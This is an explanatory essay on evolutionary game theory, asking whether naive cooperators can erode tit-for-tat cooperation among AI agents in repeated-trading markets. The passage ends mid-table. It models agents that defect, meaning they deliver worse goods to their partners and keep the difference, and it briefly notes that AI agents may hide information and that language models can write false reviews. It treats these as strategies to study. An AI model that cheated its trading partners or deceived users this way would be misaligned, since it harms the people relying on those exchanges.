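# Can populations of conditionally cooperative AI agents be eroded by naive cooperators?

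## What are conditional cooperators, naive cooperators and defectors?

In repeated interactions, conditional cooperators help partners who help in return and stop helping those who don't. Evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how behaviours spread through a population, compares them with two simpler types: naive cooperators, who help everyone whatever the others do, and defectors, who help no one. A population of conditional cooperators can keep defectors out, but it can't keep out naive cooperators in the same way, because the two types behave identically when everyone around them cooperates. Naive cooperators can therefore become more common without making anyone worse off. The question is whether their spread eventually lets defectors in, and whether this could happen among AI agents that deal with one another on people's behalf.

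In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran a small market of such agents, described in its *Project Deal* (2026). Sixty-nine employees told the company's model, Claude, what they wanted to buy and sell and how they liked to bargain. Anthropic turned their answers into instructions for 69 separate Claude agents, which struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking their users for approval. Commercial versions have followed, including a marketplace from the cryptocurrency exchange OKX where agents hire each other and settle the payments themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026).

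If such a market stayed open for years, the same agents would meet repeatedly. In each exchange, an agent could deliver what it promised, at some cost to its user, or send something worse and keep the difference. Its model and instructions together determine which it does, and with whom. That combination is the agent's policy, which a game theorist would call a strategy. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which agents traded books, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Users looking for a better policy may therefore mostly be choosing among a handful of models.

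Evolutionary theory applies even to agents that don't breed or die, if people abandon policies that do badly and adopt ones that do well. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models users who pick a language model by how well it has performed, and tracks the shares of six models over 1,000 steps of switching. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) includes the same process in its list of selection pressures that could matter more in future, describing how developers and users replace agents according to their performance after deployment.

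In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked two language models to write complete strategies for a repeated game, then converted the strategies into Python programs. Strategies written to a cooperative or neutral brief tended to cooperate first and then broadly copy the partner's last move. Most deployed agents behave less consistently than a fixed program, and how well they fit the types below has to be tested.

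### The game

The standard model of such an exchange is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows the payoffs to the agent whose moves are listed on the left.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Agent defects | T = 4 | P = 1 |

*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) uses these payoffs, but any numbers with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. A player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the partner does, yet two defectors get only 1 point each, while two cooperators get 3 each.

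*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) uses a simpler form, the donation game. A cooperator incurs a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit b, while a defector does nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets −1. Adding one point to each payoff gives the table above. This doesn't change which strategy earns more, so results for the donation game with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3 also apply to the game in the table.

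An agent has no reason to cooperate if the game is played only once. Repeating the game gives it a reason, provided nobody knows which round is the last. In a known last round, both agents would defect because no one can retaliate afterwards. There is then no threat of retaliation in the round before it either, so they would also defect there, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, as García and van Veelen (2018) point out in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Researchers therefore model the number of rounds as random. After each round, the game goes on with a continuation probability δ, so the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), which is ten if δ is 0.9 and five if it is 0.8.

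Long games would produce larger totals than short ones, so theorists normalise. If an agent earns π₀ in the first round, π₁ in the second and so on, its normalised payoff is

Π = (1 − δ)(π₀ + δπ₁ + δ²π₂ + …).

The normalised payoff is the average payoff per round, with each round weighted by the chance that the game reaches it. An agent that earns 3 in every round has a normalised payoff of 3, whatever δ is.

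### Five strategies

A strategy for the repeated game specifies what to do after every possible history. The five that matter most here depend on at most the previous round, so five probabilities describe each one completely: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and the chance after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In the column headings, C stands for cooperation and D for defection, with the agent's own last move first and its partner's second.

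| Strategy | Rule | First round | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | Cooperate, then copy the partner's last move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) | As TFT, but forgive a defection with probability q | 1 | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) | Repeat the last move after a payoff of 3 or 4, switch after 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Naive cooperator (ALLC) | Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
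| Defector (ALLD) | Never cooperate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

TFT, GTFT and WSLS are all conditional cooperators. GTFT and WSLS exist because TFT handles mistakes badly. If one of two TFT agents defects by mistake, the other defects in the next round, and they take turns retaliating until another mistake interrupts them. A GTFT agent eventually responds to a defection by cooperating, which ends the retaliation. Two WSLS agents recover even faster. The agent that defected by mistake earns 4 and defects again, while the other earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation. WSLS does badly against a defector, because it cooperates every second round and earns 0 each time.

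Without mistakes, TFT is the easiest to follow. Here are its first four rounds against three partners, with normalised payoffs for δ = 0.9.

| Partner | TFT's moves | Partner's moves | TFT's payoffs | Partner's payoffs | Normalised (TFT, partner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | C C C C | C C C C | 3 3 3 3 | 3 3 3 3 | 3, 3 |
| ALLC | C C C C | C C C C | 3 3 3 3 | 3 3 3 3 | 3, 3 |
| ALLD | C D D D | D D D D | 0 1 1 1 | 4 1 1 1 | 0.9, 1.3 |

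A defector earns more than the TFT agent it meets, 1.3 to 0.9, but less than the 3 that TFT agents earn from one another. In general, ALLD earns 4 − 3δ against TFT, which is less than 3 whenever δ exceeds 1/3, equivalent to an expected length of only one and a half rounds. ALLC never retaliates, so a defector earns 4 in every round against it, while ALLC earns nothing.

The rows for TFT and ALLC are the same in every column after the first. A TFT agent cannot tell from the moves whether its partner would have retaliated, and a user cannot tell from the earnings.

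### How the mix of strategies changes

The simplest account of copying is the replicator equation. Write xᵢ for the share of the population that uses strategy i, fᵢ for what that strategy earns on average against the current mix, and f̄ for the average over everyone. Then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

A strategy's share of the population grows if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less. In a population of half ALLC and half ALLD, the naive cooperators earn 1.5 and the defectors 2.5 against an average of 2, so defection spreads. If TFT replaces ALLC, with δ at 0.9, TFT grows when its starting share is above one eighteenth and dies out when it is below. In a population of only TFT and ALLC, everyone earns 3, so under the equation their shares stay constant whatever the mixture.

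That last result holds only because the equation assumes an infinite population, in which chance averages out. The Moran process instead models a fixed, finite number N of agents. At each step it picks one agent to copy, with probability proportional to fitness, and the copy replaces an agent drawn at random. Fitness rises with payoff π, often as exp(βπ), where β is the intensity of selection. With β = 1, an agent that earns 3 is about 7.4 times as likely to be copied as one that earns 1, but with β = 0.1 it is only about 1.2 times as likely. Willis and colleagues illustrate a step with three agents, one aggressive, one cooperative and one neutral. The process happens to copy the neutral agent and remove the aggressive one, which leaves two neutral agents and one cooperative agent. Aggression can't return after that, because copying can't bring back a strategy that no agent uses.

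A closer match to users who look around for a better agent is pairwise comparison, the rule that Tkadlec and colleagues use. One individual, F, looks at a random role model, R, and adopts R's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp[β(π_F − π_R)]).

With β = 1, someone who earns 1 and sees a role model earning 3 switches 88% of the time, while someone who earns 3 and sees a role model earning 1 switches 12% of the time. The chance of switching is 50% when β is zero, and also when the two earn the same, however large β is.

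Tkadlec and colleagues interpret β as a measure of how clearly payoffs can be evaluated, and payoffs may be hard to evaluate in practice. In Project Deal, Anthropic secretly gave some participants a weaker model in two of its four parallel markets, and those participants got worse prices. Yet of the 28 people who had the weaker model in one of these markets and the stronger model in the other, 11 preferred the weaker model's results.

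Copying can only spread strategies that are already in the population. New ones arrive by mutation. Each time an individual would copy a successful strategy, there is a small probability μ that it adopts a random one instead. Among AI agents, a mutation could be a new model release, an edited prompt or a user's experiment. In García and Traulsen's simulations of 20 agents, μ is one in a thousand.

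When two strategies earn the same payoff, their shares of the population still change by chance, as individuals happen to copy one or the other. This is called neutral drift. It is stronger in small populations, as *Evolutionary dynamics of complex multiple games* notes, because each replacement changes the shares by more.

### What it means for a strategy to be stable

A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other's stays the same. Two TFT players are in equilibrium at δ = 0.9, because switching to ALLD would cut a player's payoff from 3 to 1.3. Two ALLD players are also in equilibrium, because switching to TFT would cut a player's payoff from 1 to 0.9. The repeated game can therefore sustain cooperation but does not guarantee it.

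A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, when nearly everyone uses it, it earns strictly more than any mutant strategy that appears in small numbers. Defection meets this condition in the one-shot game, where a lone cooperator gets 0 while the defectors around it get 1. García and van Veelen report that no strategy meets it in the repeated game. Even ALLD fails, because an agent that opens with defection and then copies its partner will always defect among defectors, and so earns just as much.

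A strategy is neutrally stable if no rare mutant does better than it does. Tit-for-tat (TFT) is neutrally stable when δ = 0.9, because in a population of TFT players, defectors earn less than TFT and naive cooperators earn the same. Naive cooperators can therefore still become more common through random drift, and if there were enough of them, defectors could invade.

These three concepts describe whether a mutant has an advantage. Its fixation probability is the chance that it takes over a finite population completely. A neutral mutant, which earns the same payoff as everyone else, has a fixation probability of 1/N in a population of N. This is because, without further mutation, the whole population will eventually consist of copies of one present member, and each member is equally likely to be that one. Selection favours a mutant if its fixation probability is above 1/N. *Comparing reactive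 and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives an example from a version of the game with occasional errors, in which one TFT player among 99 defectors takes over with probability 0.013, slightly above the neutral 0.01.

The same calculation can be used to compare a defector with a naive cooperator in a TFT population. When 19 of 20 agents play TFT, with δ = 0.9 and β = 1, the remaining agent's strategy takes over about once in 8.5 million attempts if it is a defector, and once in 20 if it is a naive cooperator.

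## How do naive cooperators open the way for defectors?

Defectors (ALLD) can start to spread in a TFT population once naive cooperators (ALLC) pass a certain share of it, even if they haven't taken over completely. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion, because ALLD could not have invaded without the help of ALLC, a neutral newcomer.

Naive cooperators "soften up" a population for the defectors that come later, as Brandt and Sigmund (2005) put it in *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator*. They recount how John Maynard Smith, who defined evolutionary stability, for a time accepted a claim that tit-for-tat was evolutionarily stable, although an appendix to his own 1982 book showed that unconditional cooperation does equally well against it. Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein criticised him for this in 1984.

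### The invasion threshold

The table gives the normalised payoff of the strategy on the left against each of the three possible partners.

| | Against TFT | Against ALLC | Against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 3 | 3 | δ |
| ALLC | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| ALLD | 4 − 3δ | 4 | 1 |

TFT and ALLC differ only in the last column, because TFT stops cooperating with a defector after the first round. If defectors make up a share y of the population, TFT therefore earns δy more than ALLC, and without defectors the two earn the same.

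Now suppose that a share x of the agents are naive cooperators, the rest play TFT, and a single defector arrives. In a large population the residents almost always meet each other, so they earn R. The defector earns T in every round against ALLC, but against TFT it earns T once and P afterwards. Its average is

xT + (1 − x)[(1 − δ)T + δP] = (1 − δ)T + δP + xδ(T − P).

The first two terms on the right are what it would earn among TFT agents alone. The last term is the extra income from partners that go on cooperating after the first round. The defector does better than the residents when this total exceeds R, which happens when x is above the invasion threshold

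x* = (R − (1 − δ)T − δP) / (δ(T − P)).

When δ is 0.75, so that games last four rounds on average, a defector earns 1.75 per round against TFT, 1.25 less than the residents earn. Replacing every TFT agent with a naive cooperator would raise the defector's income by 2.25, so x* is 1.25/2.25, or about 0.56. When δ is 0.9, x* is 1.7/2.7, or about 0.63.

In the donation game the formula shortens to

x* = 1 − c/(δb).

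Longer games raise the threshold, but only up to 1 − c/b. If the benefit is three times the cost, defectors can invade once naive cooperators exceed two thirds of the population, even if the games never end. The limit is one half when the benefit is twice the cost, and nine tenths when it is ten times the cost. The greater the benefit of cooperation relative to its cost, the more naive cooperators a population can contain before defectors can invade.

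### Invasion and takeover

Defectors that earn more than the residents will spread at first, but they may not win, because as they spread they use up the naive cooperators they depend on.

Brandt and Sigmund work out what happens next with the replicator equation. Write z for the share of TFT agents and y, as before, for the share of defectors. In the donation game, the TFT share changes according to

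dz/dt = zy[δ(b − c)z − c(1 − δ)].

TFT grows whenever some defectors are present and the bracket is positive, which requires TFT's share, z, to be greater than (1 − δ)c / (δ(b − c)). With b = 3 and c = 1, this threshold is 1/6 at δ = 0.75 and 1/18 at δ = 0.9. The bracket does not include the share of naive cooperators, so TFT needs the same share to recover whether or not they are present. Naive cooperators increase defectors' payoffs, which raises the average payoff TFT has to beat, but they also earn less than TFT, which lowers that average, and the two effects cancel.

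At δ = 0.75, then, defectors can invade when naive cooperators exceed 56% of the population, but they take over only if naive cooperators exceed 83%. At δ = 0.9 the two figures are 63% and 94%. In between, defectors multiply and then die out, which Brandt and Sigmund call a kind of Pyrrhic victory. They also identify a quantity that stays constant throughout,

x^((1−δ)/δ) · z^(−1/δ) · [δ(b − c)z − c(1 − δ)],

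and it fixes the course of each invasion from its starting point. The following table applies it to populations with δ = 0.75, in which a very small number of defectors appear.

| ALLC share when defectors appear | Highest share defectors reach | Final population |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | No growth | About half ALLC, half TFT |
| 60% | 1% | About half ALLC, half TFT |
| 70% | 19% | 32% ALLC, 68% TFT |
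| 80% | 64% | 3% ALLC, 97% TFT |
| 90% | 100% | ALLD only |

In the population with 70% naive cooperators, the first defectors earn 3.33 while everyone else earns 3, so they spread. TFT's share also grows from the start, because TFT loses less to defectors than ALLC does. By the time defectors reach 19%, TFT has risen to 41% and ALLC has fallen to 40%. TFT now earns 2.57, ALLD 2.51 and ALLC 2.43. Defectors are earning only the population average, so their share stops growing. When it has fallen back to 7%, TFT is at 60%, and a defector earns 2.43 against 2.83 for TFT and 2.78 for ALLC. The defectors eventually disappear, leaving more TFT agents than before they arrived.

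When 90% of the population are naive cooperators (ALLC), the first defectors (ALLD) earn 3.78. Defectors soon make up 52% of the population, with ALLC at 39% and tit-for-tat (TFT) at 9%. TFT then earns 1.83 and ALLC 1.43, both below the average of 1.89, so both shrink. Later, when defectors have reached 94% and TFT has fallen to 5%, TFT agents meet each other so rarely that they earn 0.89, compared with 1.07 for defectors. Nothing in the model then stops defectors from taking over completely.

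Average payoff can fall sharply before a population recovers. In the population that starts with 80% naive cooperators, it drops from 3 to about 1.45 when defectors are at their peak. Recovery is also less certain than the equation implies, because real populations are finite. In a population of 20 agents with 16 naive cooperators, only four are TFT. If chance removes one of them, TFT's share falls to 15%, below the one sixth needed for recovery.

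Whether defectors succeed also depends on when they arrive. If they appear soon after ALLC crosses x*, their invasion fails and reduces the number of naive cooperators, so frequent invasion attempts can protect a cooperative population. Defectors succeed when they are absent long enough for ALLC to drift well past x*.

### Why naive cooperators may spread faster than by chance

So far ALLC has had no advantage over TFT and has spread only by neutral drift. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2015) describes two disadvantages of TFT that would favor ALLC. A TFT agent has to work out what its partner did before it can respond, which takes effort, and its retaliation lowers its own payoff when agents make mistakes.

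Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, divide the effort of checking on a partner into remembering past moves and verifying whether a move was really cooperative. They expect verification to take more effort when the partner is an AI agent, because its workings are less transparent and its designer may want it to hide information. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, give the example of an online buyer who can't easily tell whether the goods are fake. Reviews may not help much, as language models can produce plausible false ones. Software agents can keep records of past deals with very little effort, so verification is probably the harder task for them. How hard it is depends on what they trade. An agent can confirm a payment almost at once, but it may have to redo much of an analysis it commissioned in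 order to check it.

Suppose that this costs a TFT agent v points per round. Among cooperators, TFT then earns 3 − v and ALLC earns 3, so in the absence of defectors the share of naive cooperators grows according to

dx/dt = vx(1 − x).

Nothing stops this growth before ALLC reaches 100%. In a Moran process with 20 agents and β = 1, a cost of 0.1 raises the chance that one naive cooperator takes over a TFT population from 5% to 11%. With 100 agents, the chance rises from 1% to almost 10%. A larger population weakens drift, but it does little to prevent a takeover when naive cooperators have a payoff advantage.

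The cost also changes the long-run outcome. Toupo and colleagues find that under the replicator equation without mutation, ALLD eventually takes over whether the cost is small or large. If TFT recovers from one invasion, ALLC starts to displace it again as soon as the defectors are nearly gone. Brandt and Sigmund show that these swings between strategies get wider until defectors win. Mutation can turn the swings into a lasting cycle, and Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak found in 2005 that a finite population can even spend most of its time close to TFT.

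An agent could save money by checking less often. Han and colleagues model an agent that plays TFT until its partner has cooperated enough times to be trusted, and then checks only occasionally. With a threshold of three rounds and a one-in-four chance of checking after that, it makes about five checks in a ten-round game instead of ten. Strategies like this can outcompete TFT when checking has a noticeable cost, but they are easier to exploit. A partner that cooperates for three rounds and then defects exploits the agent in about three and a half of the remaining seven. ALLC also still has an advantage among cooperators, though a smaller one, because it never pays for checks.

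Errors favour ALLC even if checking doesn't reduce TFT's payoff. Naive cooperators ignore a mistaken defection, while two TFT agents start retaliating against each other. In *Duality between cooperation and defection in the presence of tit-for-tat*, Baek, Yi and Jeong (2017) calculate that in a game that never ends, however rare the errors are, two TFT agents eventually spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes: both cooperating, both defecting, and either one exploiting the other. With the payoffs used here, they average (3 + 1 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2 points per round instead of 3. If every move has a 1% chance of going wrong, a naive cooperator in the same population averages 2.95.

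Shorter games leave less time for feuds. At δ = 0.9 and the same error rate, Brandt and Sigmund's formulas give TFT agents a payoff of 2.83 among themselves and a lone naive cooperator 2.95. The 0.12 gap is about the same as the payoff lost to checking in the earlier example. Longer games therefore raise the invasion threshold for a TFT population, but they also increase the advantage of being naive.

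Unlike a checking cost, errors don't push ALLC to 100%. When nearly everyone is a naive cooperator, a TFT agent gains slightly from its partners' mistakes, because it answers each one with a defection that they don't punish. With 1% errors, δ = 0.9 and no defectors, the two strategies balance at about 93% ALLC and 7% TFT, far beyond x*. Brandt and Sigmund show that this balance lies exactly on the border of the region where defectors take over, so a small random loss of TFT agents would let defectors win.

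Conditional cooperators can also come into conflict without making mistakes. In the model in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025), they sometimes withhold cooperation from each other but not from naive cooperators. As a result, their share of the population shrinks, and defectors invade. The conditional cooperators then recover by cooperating selectively.

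Generous tit-for-tat would end many of these feuds, but Boyd and Mathew (2021) note that it is also vulnerable to indirect invasion, with ALLC again invading first. Forgiveness can reduce ALLC's advantage and still leave the population open to defectors by this route.

### What the argument assumes

This threshold holds only under random matching. If defectors met each other more often than by chance, they would have fewer victims. At δ = 0.75, x* would rise from 0.56 to 0.85 if a quarter of a defector's games were always with other defectors, and if the proportion were a third or more, defectors could not invade even a population of only naive cooperators. A marketplace that lets successful partners stay together might produce some of this sorting.

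Agents must also be unable to tell strategies apart before they play. If TFT agents could recognise defectors in advance, they could refuse to deal with them or defect from the first round. But a defector that could recognise naive cooperators would earn 4 points per round by dealing only with them, even while they were rare. A public record that an agent never retaliates could therefore be dangerous.

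Finally, the argument assumes that people copy agents that earn more. This matters most after ALLC passes the threshold x*, because it can drift that far without anyone switching to ALLD. The incentive to switch is weak at first. With 70% naive cooperators and β = 1, a user who earns 3 and sees a defector earning 3.33 adopts its policy 58% of the time, compared with 50% if both earned the same. Users who can't measure such differences, or who refuse to run an agent that cheats its partners, would slow the defectors down or stop them. Naive cooperators might still spread, since they harm nobody until a defector appears.

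## How long does cooperation last before it collapses?

Under the replicator equation, if the share of ALLC in a mixture of TFT and ALLC starts below x*, the threshold above which defectors can invade, it stays below x*. Cooperation then never collapses unless errors or the resources spent on checking favour ALLC. In a finite population, the share of ALLC drifts randomly and eventually passes x*. TFT can also replace defectors, so cooperation and defection alternate in the long run.

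### How fast drift works

In the Moran process, one agent changes its policy at each step, so each agent changes once on average every N steps, a period called a turnover here. Each step moves the share of naive cooperators by at most 1/N, and without a payoff difference the share is as likely to rise as to fall. A random walk like this needs about four times as many steps to get twice as far. The number of steps needed to cross a given range of shares is therefore proportional to N², and the number of turnovers is proportional to N.

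Suppose one naive cooperator appears in a TFT population with δ = 0.9, where the threshold x* is about 0.63. If its strategy succeeds in reaching x*, reaching it takes about 8 turnovers on average among 20 agents and about 420 among 1,000. If every user switched policies once a month, that would be eight months and 35 years, respectively. The strategy usually disappears long before that. Its chance of reaching x* is 1/(x*N), which is about 8% with 20 agents and 0.16% with 1,000.

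But a larger population also produces more mutants. If each mutation picks one of the three strategies at random, μN/3 naive cooperators appear per turnover, and each has a 1/N chance of taking over. N cancels out, so when mutations are rare, ALLC replaces TFT after an average of 3/μ turnovers in a population of any size, or 3,000 turnovers if μ is one in a thousand. Each takeover takes longer in a larger population, but takeovers begin just as often.

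This changes if TFT loses points by checking on its partners. In the earlier example, where it loses 0.1 points per round, about one naive cooperator in ten takes over. The average wait falls to about 1,400 turnovers with 20 agents and 300 with 100, so in this case a larger population loses its conditional cooperators sooner. Each takeover is also faster. Among 1,000 agents, a successful naive cooperator's strategy reaches 63% of the population in about 55 turnovers instead of 420.

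For AI agents, the population size N should be the number of independent decisions, which may be far smaller than the number of agents. If 20 companies chose the policies of 1,000 agents, each policy's share would drift about as fast as in a population of 20.

### Why a population can linger at tit-for-tat

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied repeated collapses and recoveries of cooperation in a population of ALLC, ALLD and TFT players. As Toupo and colleagues describe the model, TFT paid a complexity cost that the two unconditional strategies did not, and each strategy mutated into either of the others with equal probability. The population cycled from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD, but under some conditions it spent nearly all its time close to TFT.

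Classical theory favored always defect (ALLD), the only one of these three strategies that is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that a player who deviates alone does strictly worse. Tit-for-tat (TFT) is not an equilibrium at all once it carries a payoff penalty, because a player can avoid the penalty by switching to always cooperate (ALLC). Yet the population could spend most of its time playing TFT.

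How much of the time a finite population cooperates depends on how hard each state is to leave. TFT has a disadvantage among defectors only while it is very rare, because TFT agents earn so much from each other. In a population of 20 with δ = 0.9, three TFT agents earn more than the defectors. Chance can easily increase the number of TFT agents from one to three, and selection then favors the spread of TFT.

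The table below shows how this depends on population size. The values are for β = 1, no errors, no checking cost, and mutations so rare that each newcomer either takes over or disappears before the next one arrives.

| Agents | TFT agents needed to earn more than ALLD | Chance that one TFT agent takes over from ALLD | Chance that one naive cooperator takes over from TFT | Time spent cooperating |
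|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 14% | 5% | 76% |
| 100 | 7 | 4.7% | 1% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 57 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 113 | 0.004% | 0.05% | 8% |

Once ALLC has replaced TFT, a single defector takes over more than 60% of the time in all four populations. How much of the time a population cooperates therefore depends almost entirely on the two chances in the table. It cooperates most of the time when a lone TFT agent is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a lone ALLC agent is to take over a population of TFT agents.

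Both chances fall as the population grows. The naive cooperator's chance is always 1/N. The TFT agent's chance falls slowly at first, then exponentially, because 57 or 113 agents have to accumulate against selection before TFT has any advantage. So cooperation does best at intermediate population sizes.

*Monotone Imitation Dynamics in Large Populations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2008) proved that this holds for a whole class of copying rules, including the Moran process and several kinds of pairwise comparison, confirming a conjecture from the 2005 paper. If mutations are rare, then for any finite range of population sizes above some minimum, long enough games keep the population cooperating nearly all the time. For example, lengthening the games in the table from an average of 10 rounds to 100 raises the share of time that 1,000 agents spend cooperating from 50% to 97%, because a lone TFT agent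 then loses much less in its first round with each defector. For any fixed game length, however, ALLD wins once the population is large enough.

Fudenberg and Imhof's version differs from the 2005 model by deducting nothing from TFT's payoff and adding WSLS as a fourth strategy. Without errors, WSLS cooperates with TFT and ALLC in every round, so the population drifts among all three. With the payoffs used here, large populations playing very long games spend about two thirds of their time at TFT and one third at WSLS.

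Cooperation can become much less common if checking lowers TFT's payoff. When checking lowers it by 0.1 points per round in the population of 100, the time spent cooperating drops from 83% to about 17%. Naive cooperators replace TFT almost ten times as often, and a lone TFT agent's chance against defectors falls from 4.7% to 1.6%. For TFT to predominate in this calculation, the loss must be small enough for drift to largely outweigh the naive cooperator's advantage, which for β = 1 means well below 1/N points per round. An agent that loses points only once, when setting up checks for a long partnership, could meet that condition more easily than one that loses points in every exchange.

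### What errors do to the cycle

*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) reports much less favourable results. It models a population of 100 players in an endlessly repeated game, where each move has a 1% chance of error. The strategies include ALLC, ALLD, TFT and anti-tit-for-tat, which does the opposite of the partner's last move.

A population can escape defection, but only slowly. Because the games never end, a lone TFT agent's loss in the first round is negligible, and it earns practically the same as the defectors around it. It gains an advantage only when there is a second TFT agent to cooperate with, so its chance of taking over is 0.013, barely above neutral.

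TFT doesn't last, because errors give even a single naive cooperator (ALLC) an advantage, and ALLC easily takes over. A single defector likewise has an immediate advantage among naive cooperators. Both stages of the collapse can therefore begin with one mutant, while recovery requires TFT to become more common before it has any advantage. In the long run, the population consists entirely of defectors 61.9% of the time.

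Agents cooperate in somewhere between 20% and 38% of moves, depending on how the remaining 38.1% of the time divides among ALLC, TFT and anti-tit-for-tat. ALLC populations cooperate almost all the time, but TFT agents that make mistakes cooperate with each other in only half of all rounds, as do anti-tit-for-tat agents. ALLD remains the most common strategy in this set under both weak and strong selection, and whether agents give up a small or a large payoff to cooperate.

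Errors have an even starker effect in very large populations. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) again used endless games with occasional mistakes and let the mutation rate approach zero. With only ALLD and TFT available, the population ended up at TFT practically all the time. With ALLC added, it ended up at ALLD practically all the time. Naive cooperators gave the population a route from TFT to ALLD, even though the contest between those two strategies was unchanged.

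The proof shows why this gets worse in larger populations. As the population grows, a naive cooperator's chance of replacing TFT doesn't shrink towards zero, because errors give it an advantage. But a TFT agent's chance of replacing defectors shrinks exponentially. When a defector cooperates by accident, the TFT agent cooperates in the next round and is exploited, which slightly lowers its payoff. In a large enough population, even that small loss is very hard to overcome by chance.

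The two papers by Imhof and colleagues therefore don't contradict each other. TFT can predominate when errors are absent, games are long and ALLC has almost no advantage. A market of AI agents will probably have errors. How closely it resembles the less favourable case depends on the market's size and how often agents mistake a delay or a misunderstanding for a defection.

### Does the choice of strategies decide the result?

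In García and Traulsen's simulations of 20 agents, also with β = 1, the population spent a significant amount of time with only TFT and ALLC present, so everyone cooperated. This fits the first row of the table. But they warn that including only ALLC, ALLD and TFT makes cooperation look more successful than it should.

The cooperation rate depends partly on which strategies the model includes. If β is zero, so that payoffs have no influence, a population with rare mutations spends a third of its time at each of the three strategies. Two of them cooperate among themselves, so the cooperation rate is two thirds even without selection. For this reason, García and Traulsen object to using the 2005 model to explain how cooperation evolved, although they think it illustrates the cycle well.

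They recommend including every strategy that uses the same information as tit-for-tat (TFT). Each such strategy specifies a first move, a response to cooperation and a response to defection. Each of these can be C or D, so there are eight strategies, and the usual model leaves out five. One of the five cooperates once and then always defects. In the full set, every strategy has a mirror image that swaps cooperation and defection, so the cooperation rate is exactly one half when β is zero.

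When García and Traulsen ran the model with the larger set of strategies, cooperation fell, an effect they call "modest but noticeable", but reciprocity still evolved. TFT and ALLD were again the most common strategies under very strong selection. Under weaker selection other strategies also mattered, and the agent that cooperates only once could be about as common as ALLD. The bias is therefore a reason to distrust the exact percentages in a three-strategy model, but not to doubt the cycle, because the larger set still contains naive cooperators and defectors and drift still connects them.

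Cooperation also depends on which mutations can occur. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) dropped the usual assumption that every strategy is equally likely to mutate into every other. The alternatives they considered reasonable led to less cooperation, both in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a game about punishment. Mutations among AI agents probably aren't uniform. Editing a prompt may turn a TFT agent into a more forgiving one more easily than into a defector, and a new model release could introduce the same new policy to many agents at once.

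Larger strategy sets don't always reduce cooperation. In the 2016 comparison, agents that could respond to their own last move as well as their partner's generally cooperated more, mainly because they could use win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS). Leaving out a successful conditional cooperator can bias a model as much as leaving out a defector.

### Two waiting times

Write t_C for the average time from recovery to the next collapse, and t_D for the average time from collapse to recovery. If transitions are short compared with both, and cooperative populations cooperate nearly all the time, the long-run level of cooperation is

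t_C / (t_C + t_D).

With 20 agents, δ = 0.9, β = 1 and a mutation rate of μ = 0.001, again without errors or costs, t_C is about 3,400 turnovers and t_D about 1,100, which gives the 76% average in the table. Halving the mutation rate would double both times and leave the average unchanged, so the same average can occur with a collapse every few years or every few centuries.

If users changed policies once a month, 3,400 turnovers would take nearly 300 years, but if software changed them every hour, they would take less than five months. More frequent mutation would shorten the waits further, but it can also change their relative lengths. Tkadlec and colleagues find that intermediate mutation rates lead to high levels of cooperation, partly because they make defectors less stable.

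For people entering a new market, the long-run average may matter less than the time to the first collapse. A population of 20 TFT agents with these settings has a little under a one-in-four chance of falling to defectors within its first 1,000 turnovers. If it falls, recovery takes another 1,100 turnovers on average.

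## Is any conditional strategy immune?

Other conditional cooperators forgive more than tit-for-tat (TFT), remember more or punish harder. Since the 1980s, game theorists have looked for one that can keep defectors (ALLD) out for good, even while naive cooperators (ALLC) drift in, but they have mostly produced proofs that none exists unless agents make mistakes.

### Two mutants at once

The political scientist Robert Axelrod argued that strategies like TFT, which won his computer tournaments, are evolutionarily stable. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that this is false of every pure strategy, meaning one that never randomises. No single type of mutant can do better than TFT in a long enough game, but two types together can.

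In *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, Brembs (1996) explains this argument with an example. Tit-for-two-tats (TF2T) defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row. Suspicious tit-for-tat (STFT) defects in the first round and then copies its partner. TFT and TF2T always cooperate with each other, so neither has an advantage in a population containing only those two strategies. They differ against STFT, as the following table shows for δ = 0.75.

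| Strategy | Its moves | STFT's moves | Its payoffs | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
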